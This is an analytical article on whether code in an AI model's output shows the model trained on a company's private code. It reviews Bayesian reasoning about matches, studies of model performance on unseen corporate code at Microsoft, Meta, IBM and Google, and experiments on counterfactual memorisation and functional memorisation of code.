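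In *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, Stan (2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher caught a coding tool from Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, uploading users' local repositories without consent. Z.ai apologised and published the tool's source code. Private code clearly left its owners' computers in this case, but the report describes no model that later reproduced any of it. The uploads alone also don't show that a model was trained on the code.

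Other complaints contain no matching code. For example, *GitHub Copilot Training on Private Repositories*, a 2024 blog post, relies on a reply from Copilot that private repositories were part of its training.

Few first-hand accounts describe a company finding code it had never published in a model's output and include the prompt, the output and the original for comparison. Lasso and Adafruit documented their tests, but Lasso's repository had briefly been public and Adafruit's code was meant to be public. The shortage of accounts doesn't show that such matches are rare, because a company would usually have to publish the code it wanted to keep secret to prove a match, and probably admit to a leak as well.

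### How much a match should count

A company can use Bayes' rule to combine a match with what it already knew. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that the company's code was in a model's training data, and that a model trained on the code would follow a given idiom in half of its answers to a suitable request. Suppose also that the idiom is conventional, so a model not trained on the code would follow it 20% of the time.

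In a hypothetical group of 10,000 companies in this position, each making one request, the model trained on the code of 100, and 50 of these see a match. Of the other 9,900, 1,980 also see a match. So only 50 of the 2,030 companies with a match, or about 2.5%, had their code in the training data. A match therefore raises the probability that the model trained on a company's code from 1% to about 2.5%.

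If u is the chance of a match without training on the code, the general calculation is:

probability of training, given a match = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × u)

The result depends heavily on u:

| What matched | Chance of a match without training on the code (u) | Probability that the code was in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional idiom | 1 in 5 | 2.5% |
| Four log fields in the house order, if all orders are equally likely | 1 in 24 | 11% |
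| The name `settlement_batch_reconcile` | 1 in 80 | 29% |
| A random string | 1 in a million | 99.98% |

Under these assumptions, training is the more likely explanation when u is below about 1 in 200. Many idioms that engineers consider distinctive would have a higher u than that, especially when the prompt includes a few lines of the company's own code.

The result also depends on the starting probability, which the company might reasonably raise from 1% to 20% if it learns that several engineers used a tool that uploaded their repositories. The same conventional idiom would then bring it to about 38%. At the other extreme, if a model finished training before anybody wrote the code, no match can show that the model trained on it. This is nearly the situation with Amazon's prompts and the original ChatGPT.

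The 99.98% figure also depends on two generous assumptions, one of which is that a model trained on a random string would produce it half the time. A model may well fail to memorise a string that appears only once in its training data. If it would produce the string only one time in a thousand, the figure falls to about 91%.

The other assumption, that u is one in a million, causes a larger error. That might be the chance of guessing the string, but u has to include every way of producing it without training. Lasso's cached pages contained hundreds of keys and tokens. If Copilot had returned one of them, a company that considered only guessing would have concluded that its key was almost certainly in the training data, when Copilot could have copied it from Bing. Allowing a 1% chance that a search tool supplied the string reduces the probability that it was in the training data from 99.98%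 to about 34%, which is another reason for the company to check its logs first.

### Nobody reports a miss

The calculation also assumes that the company chose one idiom in advance and made one request. In practice, engineers notice whatever looks familiar in an answer. The payments company's engineer noticed the macro, the word order and the log format only after they appeared, and would have been just as struck by other house conventions.

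Suppose a company has 50 conventions that could appear in an answer, and an unexposed model has a 2% chance of producing each one. If the company names one convention beforehand and it appears, the probability that the model trained on the code rises from 1% to about 20%. If the company instead accepts any of the 50 as a match, an unexposed model has a 64% chance of producing at least one, assuming the conventions are independent. A match then raises the probability only to about 1.6%, even if it is the same line of code.

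Of the 10,000 imaginary companies with a conventional idiom, 2,030 saw a match. If one in a hundred of those went public, readers would see about 20 false alarms, and there would be about a 40% chance that at least one report was genuine. We should therefore expect a steady supply of such stories even if models hardly ever reproduced private code.

Selective reporting can also hide real cases. A company that finds a secret key in a model's output has reason to replace the key and keep quiet, while an engineer who sees a familiar macro can share a screenshot with little risk. Public reports may therefore overrepresent weak matches.

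The payments company's fifty repeated requests would avoid part of this problem if the company wrote down beforehand which conventions it was looking for. If an unexposed model follows a convention 2% of the time, 50 requests should produce about one match. A model that has learned the convention and follows it half the time should produce about 25. But the company can't know whether the first rate is 2% or 20% unless somebody tests models on company code they could not have trained on.

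## Tests on company code the models had not seen

In tests at Microsoft and Meta, models that had never trained on the company's internal code restored between 14% and 25% of hidden ordinary lines exactly, though they could see the surrounding code. Models did less well when they had to write code for an unfamiliar library or answer questions about a company without access to its documents.

### Microsoft's unpublished code

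Ahmed and colleagues took 10,000 C# functions and 10,000 C++ functions from Microsoft's largest codebases, which included developer tools, online services, desktop software and internal infrastructure. They took the same number in each language from popular open-source projects on GitHub. In one test they picked a random token in each function and asked the model to supply it, given everything that came before. In another they did the same with a random line. These are the shares that Code-Davinci-002 got exactly right:

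| What the model had to supply | Public code | Microsoft code |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, C# | 71.32% | 71.59% |
| Next token, C++ | 71.93% | 64.42% |
| Whole line, C# | 24.49% | 25.07% |
| Whole line, C++ | 33.46% | 21.63% |

In C#, the model did equally well on public and private code, even though it had trained on public code from GitHub and had probably seen many of the public functions.

In C++, accuracy was clearly lower on Microsoft's code than on public code, and it fell most on names. When the next token belonged to a name, accuracy fell from 58.99% on public code to 46.15% on Microsoft's. For all other tokens, such as keywords and brackets, it fell from 79.76% to 73.90%. Names made up just over a third of the tokens but accounted for slightly more than half of the overall drop. Unfamiliar names may also have caused some of the rest, because a model that doesn't recognise a name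 can also mispredict the punctuation after it.

One explanation is that Microsoft's C++ is unusual. Ahmed and colleagues found evidence for this when they asked the models to summarise functions in English. For each function, they searched a pool of public and Microsoft code for similar functions to use as examples in the prompt. Microsoft's code made up 4% of the C++ pool but supplied 33% of the examples, so its C++ functions resembled each other much more than they resembled public ones. In C#, Microsoft's code made up 16% of the pool and supplied 21% of the examples. Microsoft's C++ names also split into more fragments than public ones, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

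The other explanation is that Code-Davinci-002 had memorised some of the public C++, which would inflate the score that Microsoft's code is compared with. Its 33% on public C++ lines is out of line with its other scores, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second model in the study, did about equally well on both sets, restoring 15.28% of public C++ lines and 15.05% of Microsoft's. But it predicted single tokens less well in Microsoft's C++, by about four percentage points, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ahmed and colleagues couldn't examine the training data and don't claim to know the cause. They suggest that Microsoft's organisation, the habits of particular projects or the age of the code might explain why its C++ differs.

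### Continuing a convention and producing one

The line test shows only that a model can continue a convention already in its context. In the payments company's `ledger_entry_post`, for example, a model could restore the `LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR` at the start of the fourth line by copying it from the third.

Another test by Ahmed and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether models follow a convention unprompted. They gave the models an English description of a function and asked for the whole function, with none of its code in the prompt. This time the models did worse on Microsoft's code than on public code in C# as well. On CodeBLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely generated code matches the original in wording and structure, Code-Davinci-002 scored 29.88 on public C# and 23.55 on Microsoft's. In C++ it scored 16.90 on public code and 13.27 on Microsoft's. The models still had some help,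 because each prompt for a Microsoft function included four other Microsoft functions with their descriptions.

Code-Davinci-002 scored higher on Microsoft's C# when the prompt contained the best-matching public examples (27.33) than when it contained the best-matching Microsoft ones (24.84), probably because there were more public examples to choose from. For C++, Microsoft's examples helped more, with a score of 15.28 against 13.19 for public ones. An engineer who recognises "our style" in a C# answer may therefore be seeing conventions common to C# code in general, while the same reaction to a C++ answer might be better evidence of Microsoft's own style. The study covers only one company's code and only functions of up to 400 tokens.

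Models do poorly on questions that give them no pattern to continue. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) tested seven models on a range of workplace tasks. All seven scored below 0.3 for correctness on factual questions, which the paper attributes to a lack of proprietary knowledge. The same models scored between 0.84 and 0.97 for coherence when asked to write new content. These weren't coding tasks, but the contrast resembles the one between following a coding convention and guessing the arbitrary choices a company made within it.

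### Newer models in private repositories

Both of the OpenAI models in the Microsoft study are now several generations old. More recent tests mostly use agents, which can search a repository, edit several files and run the code, so they measure something different. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) contains 1,865 software tasks from 41 repositories, and some of the tasks would take a professional engineer days. Eighteen of the repositories contain proprietary code that early-stage startups agreed to share. Scale Labs, part of the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, counts 276 tasks in this private set and describes the code as unlikely to have been in any model's training data, which is a weaker assurance than Microsoft's researchers could give about their own files.

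In 2025 the leading models solved a smaller share of the private tasks than of the public ones. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* summary, Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7% to 17.8% and GPT-5 from 23.1% to 14.9%. There were only 276 private tasks, so Opus's drop could be due to chance, but GPT-5's probably isn't.

Lack of exposure is one possible reason for the fall, but the startups' tasks may also have been harder. The test set-up also affects scores a great deal. On Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, GPT-5 solved 36.3% of the public tasks at a high reasoning setting, with no limit on cost and up to 250 steps per task. That is 13 percentage points above its earlier public score, while the difference between public and private code was only 8 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 43.7% on the same leaderboard. Today's best models are much stronger than these, so the 2025 percentages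 are out of date.

These agents could also read the whole repository. An agent that needs to know how a startup handles errors can open a neighbouring file. It passes if its code passes the tests, even if the code doesn't follow the house style. A good score on private code shows that a model can work with conventions it has just read.

Some researchers use a model's poor performance to help confirm that it hasn't seen the code. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) introduces UnseenCodeBench, which covers several codebases and programming languages because earlier private benchmarks usually covered only one of each. Part of the check that the code is unseen is to run the models without any information about the codebases and see how well they perform. This is reasonable for measuring how much a model gains from extra training, but it would be a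 bad way to find out how well models predict private conventions. A model that predicted them very well would look as if it had seen the code, and the researchers might then discard the codebases that mattered most.

### Writing code for an unfamiliar library

Much of a company's code calls its own libraries, and a call that follows the naming rules can still fail. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write working code that used unfamiliar libraries.

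Zhang and colleagues used two recent public libraries as substitutes for private ones, which are hard for researchers to obtain. One is ndonnx, which handles arrays of numbers and has 179 functions and other callable parts. The other is numba-cuda, which is for running Python code on graphics processors and has 725. Both were first released in June 2024, and the researchers chose models whose training data was unlikely to include the versions they used. Five experienced programmers wrote 356 tasks, most of which require combining several library functions, and tests to check the answers.

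The models tried each task with no documentation, and then with a correct description of every function the task required. These descriptions were in the prompt, so the results did not depend on a search tool finding the right pages. Even with them, DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, failed most of the tasks on the first attempt. It solved 38% of the ndonnx tasks, up from 27% without documentation, and 39% of the numba-cuda tasks, up from 30%.

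In one failure, the model called `ndonnx.multiply` on unconverted data. The function needs at least one input in the library's own array format, and the documentation covered both this requirement and the function that converts other data to that format. In another failure, the model passed only one argument to `ndonnx.where`, which takes three. Zhang and colleagues also counted how often code from three smaller models used the functions that each task required. With correct documentation, the models used only 47% of these functions for ndonnx and 53% for numba-cuda. A programmer can sometimes solve a task with different functions, so not all of these omissions were mistakes.

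Without documentation, these three models had to guess function names, and they often guessed right. On average, 26% of their calls to ndonnx were to functions that don't exist. Many of the library's names, such as `multiply`, `where` and `sum`, are the same as in NumPy, a popular public library for the same kind of work. For numba-cuda, only 8% of the calls were to functions that don't exist, but the models may not have inferred the names. The library grew out of a component that had been part of Numba, another public library, for years, so the models could have learned many of its functions there.

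Wrong guesses can also suggest that a model is extending a public pattern. In a follow-up study, *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show a model calling an `average` function in ndonnx, which doesn't have one, although NumPy does. Similarly, a model might write `ldg_gz_seek` for the payments company because zlib has a `gzseek`, even though the company had never needed to write that function. A few such inventions among the correct names would suggest, but not prove, that the model was guessing all of them.

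### Learning a library without seeing code that uses it

Zhang and colleagues then trained the three smaller models to use the libraries. Like a company with a new internal library, they had very little real code to train on, so they had each model write its own. In their method, PriCoder, the model is given the descriptions of a few functions, then invents a programming task and solves it. PriCoder discards solutions that contain syntax errors or fail tests, and a language model then judges whether the task is realistic and the solution does what it should. PriCoder combines the surviving tasks into harder ones and repeats the process. Each model trained on 20,000 of its own examples for ndonnx or 6,000 for numba-cuda.

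The filtering matters because models make many mistakes with a library they don't know. When Zhang and colleagues simply asked DeepSeek-V3 for 200 training examples, with the full ndonnx documentation in the prompt, 46% had obvious runtime errors.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved on the first attempt:

| Library and model | No documentation | Correct documentation | After PriCoder training |
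|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.4% | 38.1% | 48.2% |
| ndonnx, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% |
| ndonnx, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 30.4% | 32.3% |
| numba-cuda, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% | 24.1% |
| numba-cuda, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 35.6% |
| numba-cuda, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 23.6% |

In five of the six cases, the trained models did better with no documentation in their prompts than the untrained models did with all of it. When Zhang and colleagues also counted tasks solved within three or five attempts, the gains over the untrained models ranged from 13.5 to 31.7 percentage points. Giving the trained models the correct documentation raised every first-attempt score further.

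They also compared PriCoder with three methods that search the documentation for relevant functions. On average, these methods found between 4% and 23% of the functions a task required, and using their results sometimes lowered a model's score. The simplest method, for example, reduced DeepSeek-Coder's score on ndonnx from 20.4% to 15.0%.

PriCoder's training data contained no code from anybody who had used the library. The models learned to use it from descriptions of its functions. If the payments company had given its partner banks a reference manual, and the manual had ended up in some model's training data, that model might write fluent code for the company's library without having seen the company's repository. A correct call therefore shows at most that the model knows the interface. Evidence that the model had seen the company's code would have to come from something the manual leaves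 out, such as how the company's engineers wrote the body of a function.

### Learning from error messages

Programmers also learn a library by running their code and seeing what breaks. Li and colleagues' system, MemCoder, does something similar without changing the model's weights. After each task, it runs the model's code and saves short notes for later prompts. The notes cover single functions, combinations of functions and whole tasks, because models made mistakes at all three levels even with correct documentation. In one case, a model called only real functions but summed the numbers in each row when it needed their average.

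When Li and colleagues added MemCoder to systems that search the documentation, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose by an average of 18.4 percentage points. Larger models also improved. For example, the proprietary model GLM-4-Plus went from 33% to 69% on ndonnx with one of the search methods.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with learning the library. MemCoder worked through the tasks one after another and could reuse earlier solutions when a similar task came up. Turning off the notes about whole tasks reduced Llama-3.1's score on numba-cuda from 46% to 16%. It reduced GLM-4-Plus's score only from 71% to 68%, so the stronger model depended much less on earlier solutions.

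Coding agents now routinely run code and read the errors. If an agent writes `ldg_gzip_open` and the compiler suggests `ldg_gz_open`, the agent will use the suggested name, and the engineer will see only the corrected version. The payments company would need the record of failed attempts, as well as the prompt and the search results, to rule out that the agent got the name from an error message.

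### What training on the company's code adds

Meta has measured the effect of exposure directly. Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, describe CodeCompose, an internal coding assistant. They started with InCoder, a small public model, and trained it further on a few billion lines of Meta's code. Then they hid a piece of code that ran to the end of a line, about 39 characters on average, in each of 20,000 files that they had kept out of the training data. The model saw the code before the gap, some of the code after it, and the file's name and location. Murali and colleagues compared the public model with two trained versions:

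| Language | Public model | Trained on Meta's code, original format | Trained on Meta's code, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 23.1% | 35.5% | 48.8% |
| Hack | 14.2% | 37.8% | 57.7% |
| Flow (JavaScript) | 18.6% | 30.8% | 52.2% |
| C++ | 23.4% | 24.2% | 40.0% |

The best version restored 40% to 58% of the hidden code exactly, 1.7 to 4.1 times as often as the public model. The range in the paper's summary is 1.4 to 4.1, but the 1.4 comes from BLEU, a looser measure of overlap.

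Part of the improvement came from a change in Meta's training format. The original format hid random stretches of code, as InCoder's developers had done. The new format hid code starting at points where the assistant would make suggestions, such as after an opening bracket or an equals sign, and included the file's name and location, which made the training much more like the test. In C++, training on Meta's code in the original format added only 0.8 percentage points, and the new format added another 15.8. Murali and colleagues don't report a model trained in the new format on public code alone, so we can't tell how much of the 15.8-point gain required Meta's code.

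The model improved most on Hack, a language that Meta developed and that has relatively little public code. Training probably taught the model the language itself as well as Meta's conventions, so a company that writes ordinary Python shouldn't expect a fourfold improvement from training on its own code.

Meta kept the test files out of training, but the model could still have memorised the same line or name from other files. One engineer reported that CodeCompose supplied the name of a global variable they had forgotten. Others complained that it invented functions, or suggested plausible arguments that didn't match the real function. So models trained on a company's code also get details wrong, particularly rare names, and an invented name doesn't show that a model has never seen the code.

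Extra training might improve a model even if the data doesn't come from the company. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) controlled for this in *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*. They trained small models from scratch on more than 2,000 projects, leaving out code from Apache and Spring, two software organisations whose code is public. They then trained copies of these models on one organisation's past code and tested them on changes that its developers made later. This comparison is cleaner than Meta's because the researchers knew what the original models had been trained on.

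The organisation's code produced a statistically significant improvement for 64% of the 136 developers in the study and made results significantly worse for only one. Similar amounts of extra code from elsewhere didn't have the same effect. Most of the Apache developers gained less than ten percentage points, but a few gained far more. One developer's score rose from 23.6% to 75.8%, perhaps because the later changes repeated a lot of earlier code.

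Giagnorio and colleagues also tested Code Llama, a larger model whose training data very probably included code from both organisations. Further training on an organisation's code still produced a significant improvement for 11 of 20 developers. Exposure is therefore a matter of degree, and a model trained once on a company's code, among billions of other files, may follow the company's conventions much less reliably than a model trained on little else. So if a public model fails to follow the payments company's conventions, the company's code may still have been in its training data.

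### Idioms improve more than logic

IBM's tests show which parts of the code benefit. Finkler and colleagues tried their 8-billion-parameter model on several kinds of gaps in the private database program, and counted the edits needed to turn the model's output into the developer's code. A lower number is better. They gave one version of the model similar snippets from the codebase to read and trained another on the codebase:

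| Code to complete | Original model | With similar snippets | Trained on the codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments of a logging call | 347 | 170 | 129 |
| Arguments of other function calls | 84 | 82 | 42 |
| Body of a function | 404 | 338 | 321 |
| Body of a `for` loop | 284 | 301 | 238 |
| Body of an `if` statement | 188 | 194 | 229 |
| Body of an `else` branch | 186 | 171 | 189 |

Training greatly improved the models' logging and function calls, where the codebase repeats the same patterns. It did not improve the bodies of `if` and `else` statements, where the developer decides what the program should do in a particular case. There were only 13 to 16 tests for each kind of body, so the small differences mean little, but Finkler and colleagues found much the same in a second private program, written in Java. Before training, a larger model didn't help much either, as the original 8-billion-parameter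 models were competitive with one nine times their size.

The snippets alone halved the edits needed for logging calls, so a coding assistant could pick up much of that idiom by searching the repository. Neither method reliably supplied the private logic, which is usually what a company most wants to protect. Whether somebody could extract that logic from a model trained on the code is a separate question.

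### Google's comparison with a strong model

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Gemini, one of the strongest models available at the time, whereas IBM and Meta had started from small models. Google trained a version called Gemini for Google on about a trillion tokens of internal data, including code, code reviews, documentation, records of how engineers fixed failed builds, and production logs. In September 2025, it ran a blind trial in which 29,000 of its developers used either Gemini for Google or ordinary Gemini.

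Developers with the internal version needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation. They accepted 4.5% more of the code blocks it suggested, and the code they accepted was 16.8% more likely to remain in the final submission. The ordinary model took many more turns to get Google's internal build rules and imports right. Build rules are a good example of a private idiom because they are short, rigid and hard to guess from public code. Some developers noticed the difference and tried to leave the trial to get the internal version back.

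The difference on benchmarks was much smaller. Gemini for Google scored 1.05 times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's internal engineering tasks, and 1.04 times as high on changes to internal code. But it also scored 1.05 times as high on SWE-bench Verified, which uses problems from public projects. Since training on Google's data seems to have helped about as much on public tasks as on internal ones, the internal benchmarks give little evidence that knowledge of Google's private code caused the gains.

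The trial and the benchmarks may disagree because they measure different things. A benchmark answer that needs one more import might count as a success or a failure, while a developer who gets that answer has to ask again and wait. Kini and colleagues also trained the internal version on records of which suggestions Google's developers had accepted, so it may have learned what those developers like as well as how their code works.

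Training on private code can weaken a model's general programming ability. In Google's first attempt, the company continued training a finished Gemini model on internal data, and its score on competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%. Google then started from an earlier stage of Gemini's training and mixed in some of the original data, and the resulting model scored 12.0%. Comparing the original Gemini with the first attempt would understate what exposure to private code adds, because the exposed model had also become worse at programming in general.

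### What the gap can say about a match

Meta's figures can replace some of the guesses in the earlier calculation, which started from a 1% chance that a company's code was in the training data. With the training format unchanged, the public model restored 23.1% of the hidden Python and the model trained on Meta's code restored 35.5%. If the payments company saw one such piece restored, that 1% would rise to about 1.5%. With the Hack figures it would rise to 2.6%, and with the C++ figures it would barely change. An engineer therefore learns almost nothing about the training data from seeing one familiar line completed correctly when the surrounding code is in the prompt.

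These figures are averages, so they don't show how much more a match on the company's table of 12 severity levels would count. The trained model restored 35.5% of the Python and the public model restored 23.1%, so at least a third of what the trained model restored must have been code the public model had missed. The totals don't show which lines needed exposure.

The size of the gap depends on the unexposed model and its prompt as much as on the private code. The gap tends to be smaller when the model is better at inferring conventions or can search the repository for them. This may partly explain why Google's internal benchmarks showed so little difference while Meta's older and much smaller model improved so much, though the two companies' tests are too different to compare directly. A small gap would then mean that the conventions were easy to work out or look up, but it would not show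 whether the model had memorised some unusual function.

None of these studies measured how often an unexposed model would produce a particular house idiom in an empty chat, which is what the payments company most needs to know. The ndonnx tests without documentation come closest, but that library borrows many of its names from a famous public library. Finding out whether exposure explains one particular line would require training the same model with and without the code that contains it, then prompting both for that line.

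## Experiments that remove code from training

Researchers have compared models trained with and without particular text, first for prose and more recently for code. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, took passages that a model could complete, deleted exact copies of them from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Meeus and colleagues compared code models before and after a round of training on particular functions. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, only the models with that training produced code that behaved the same but shared little of the wording.

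### Scoring a text with and without exposure

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, gave the comparison a precise form. (They are a different team from the one that ran the ndonnx tests.) They define the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), given that S contains x] − E[M(A(S′), x), given that S′ does not contain x]

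S and S′ are random samples from the same collection of documents. A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well a model does on x, and E averages over many samples and training runs. The first term is therefore the average score of the exposed models, and the second is that of the reference models. A text counts as memorised if the difference is large.

For M, Zhang and colleagues used accuracy per token. They gave the model the real text up to each point and checked whether its most probable next token was correct. Suppose researchers test models this way on the payments company's table of 12 error codes, counting only the severity levels. The exposed models get 11 right on average, and the reference models get 3, as many as random guessing among four levels would. The table's score is then 11/12 − 3/12, or about 0.67. If both groups got the word order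 of `settlement_file_read` right 90% of the time, that convention would score zero, even though the exposed models had seen the name in training.

The subtraction removes most other explanations for a match. Both groups of models get the same prompt and no search tool, and both have trained on similar samples of public C++. A common convention, or a published relative of the private code, raises both averages by about the same amount, so it cancels out. Averaging over many models also removes most of the luck of any single training run. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) likewise treats a large difference as a sign that exposure to the text itself improved performance.

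The method needs access to the training data and a lot of computing power. For each of three text collections (web pages, news articles and Wikipedia), Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models of about 112 million parameters each. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could score every document. Doing this with a current frontier model would be far too expensive.

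Unusual text scored highest, such as tables, lists, passages in several languages and text entirely in capitals. One press release in capitals scored 0.65, meaning exposed models correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than reference models did. A report on new stock options for a property company scored only 0.04 because the collection contained many almost identical reports about other companies. The most difficult texts also scored low because even the exposed models had failed to learn them.

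A company's macro would behave like the stock-option report, because deleting one file that uses the macro leaves all the others. The macro would contribute almost nothing to any single file's score, even if the model had learned it only from this company. To measure what the model had learned from the company, x in the formula would have to be the whole repository and every copy of it.

### Deleting passages and training again

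Liu and colleagues studied what happens when researchers also delete training text that only partly overlaps with a passage. They first trained models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly when it always picked the most probable token. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these passages.

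Next, they deleted those passages from the training data. The mildest filter removed only exact copies of all 50 tokens. The stricter ones removed any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the passages. After each kind of deletion, they trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the completion test. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

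| What the researchers deleted | Training text left | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.1% | 1.1% |

The other sizes, from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters, gave similar results. Between 40% and 48% of the passages survived the mildest filter, and between 1.0% and 1.8% survived the strictest.

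These percentages apply only to passages that the first model could already complete, so they don't mean that a model can complete 40% of text it has never seen. Not every lost completion shows that the model had memorised the deleted passage, because two models trained on exactly the same data would probably disagree about some passages too. Each comparison used one model of each kind instead of averaging over hundreds.

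Most of what survived the mildest filter seems to have had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. One survivor was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The filter had removed that exact text, but other pages quoted the amendment with a comma missing or a few words cut. Another was an advertisement from an essay-writing service that appeared on many pages, with a different essay topic each time. Liu and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of a small random sample of survivors and found some for each.

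After the strictest filtering, the model could still reproduce mainly simple patterns, such as the ten times table, a run of consecutive dates and the letters of an alphabetical index. It could also reproduce a list of US presidents with their terms of office. Those names and dates don't follow a pattern, but the model could have learned them from pages that worded them differently and then put the list together. A model could likewise reproduce the function names in a private library after every source file had been removed from its training data, if it had seen them in a manual or a support forum.

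The strictest filter also removed about 31% of the training text, or some 10 billion tokens. Much of that text probably shared only an ordinary five-token phrase with the passages. The new model therefore lost a lot of material it could have drawn inferences from, so the 1.1% may underestimate inference. The ten-token filter removed much less unrelated text but probably let more near-duplicates through.

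Liu and colleagues found no cases of what they call "creative generalization", meaning a completion that went beyond reconstructing similar text or continuing a recognisable pattern. This supports the view that a long exact match usually has a source. But their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model might work out passages that these could not. The test also required 25 consecutive correct tokens, so the result doesn't apply to short names.

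The results also affect what a company can expect if it persuades a developer to delete the company's code from its training data. Researchers on machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, usually treat retraining without the data as the ideal result. Liu and colleagues retrained without the data, and some of the deleted passages still appeared in the output. If a developer removed the payments company's repository and retrained its model, the new model could still write `settlement_file_read`. It could also reproduce less predictable code if a supplier's slightly edited copy had stayed in the data.

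### Learning a text from scrambled copies

After the deletion experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to teach a model a text without ever showing it an intact copy. Their main examples were a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. Each excerpt was about 250 tokens long and too recent for the models to have plausibly trained on it. The researchers made 2,000 altered versions of each text and fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these versions.

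They altered the texts in three main ways:

- Cutting the text into pieces and surrounding each piece with random tokens mostly failed when the pieces were 25 tokens long. Some models succeeded with pieces of 100 tokens.
- Replacing individual tokens with random ones worked very well. Even the smallest model learned to complete the original word for word when about half the tokens in every version were random.
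- Switching letters at random between upper and lower case also worked in most settings. To a reader the text is still recognisable, but a model splits "sTRinG" into different tokens from "string", so an altered copy can have almost no tokens in common with the original.

Token frequencies make the second result less surprising. With half the tokens replaced in each of 2,000 versions, the correct token appears at each position about 1,000 times. The wrong tokens are scattered across a vocabulary of many thousands, so hardly any appear twice at the same position. A model that learns the most common token at each position will therefore learn the original text. Larger models generally did better, and some needed only a few steps of training.

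These models had memorised the texts in any ordinary sense, because the altered copies contained nearly all the information in the originals. But developers often check for overlap by searching the training data for a shared run of tokens, and such a search could have missed the altered copies. A developer could therefore truthfully tell the payments company that a search had not found its file, even though the data contained many imperfect copies. The weak results for short pieces suggest that a model would memorise less from scattered fragments, such as snippets pasted into chat sessions, than from noisy copies of the whole file.

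All of these experiments used prose. Code can be completely reworded and still have the same logic, so a thorough test for memorised code has to run the code.

### Testing what the code does

Meeus and colleagues avoided training models from scratch by using saved versions of open models. For OLMo-3, the reference model was the version saved after its main training, and the exposed model was the version saved after a further stage of training on selected data, including the code in the study. They tested two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, in much the same way.

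The study used a small language model to pick out functions with business rules, thresholds or other internal logic, since their owners might reasonably object to a leak. Only 7–10% of the functions the model checked qualified. The study used 5,000 from each collection of code, except for Rust and Go, which had fewer. Each prompt contained the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but not the written description of what the function does.

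In their definition, x is the original function, x_T is the exposed model's version and x_R is the reference model's version. The exposed model has functionally memorised x if all three of these conditions hold:

1. SIM_func(x, x_T) ≥ 0.8, so the exposed model's version behaves like the original.
2. SIM_text(x, x_T) < 0.75, so it doesn't closely resemble the original in wording.
3. SIM_func(x, x_R) < 0.8, so the reference model's version does not behave like the original.

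SIM_text is BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many runs of one to four tokens two texts share. Functional similarity is the proportion of test cases in which two functions do the same thing:

SIM_func(x, x*) = (1/N) × Σ 1[Exec(x, I_k) = Exec(x*, I_k)]

Here x* is either generated version, N is the number of test cases, and I_k is everything the function needs to run in case k, such as its arguments and the contents of any file it reads. Exec is everything an observer could detect when the function runs, including the value it returns, any error, calls to other services and changes to files. Each term in the sum is 1 if the two functions produce identical results and 0 if they don't. Two functions that agree in eight cases out of ten have a similarity of 0.8.

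Code from a real project is difficult to run because it usually depends on other files, databases or websites. Meeus and colleagues gave each function to an AI agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. The agent built stand-ins for whatever was missing and designed ten test cases from the original function, without seeing the generated versions. A test counted only if the original ran in at least eight cases, these cases covered at least 80% of its lines, and it produced at least two different results. Without the last requirement, a function that always returned zero in the tests would match any other function that did the same.

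The agents could test about 90% of the functions in most collections and 80% in Rust. For one Python collection, a simpler method could test only 12.8%. It asked the same model for test cases and gave it one chance to correct the set-up code. When the researchers repeated the tests on one collection with other agents, the scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.79, so the verdict on a single function could change with the agent.

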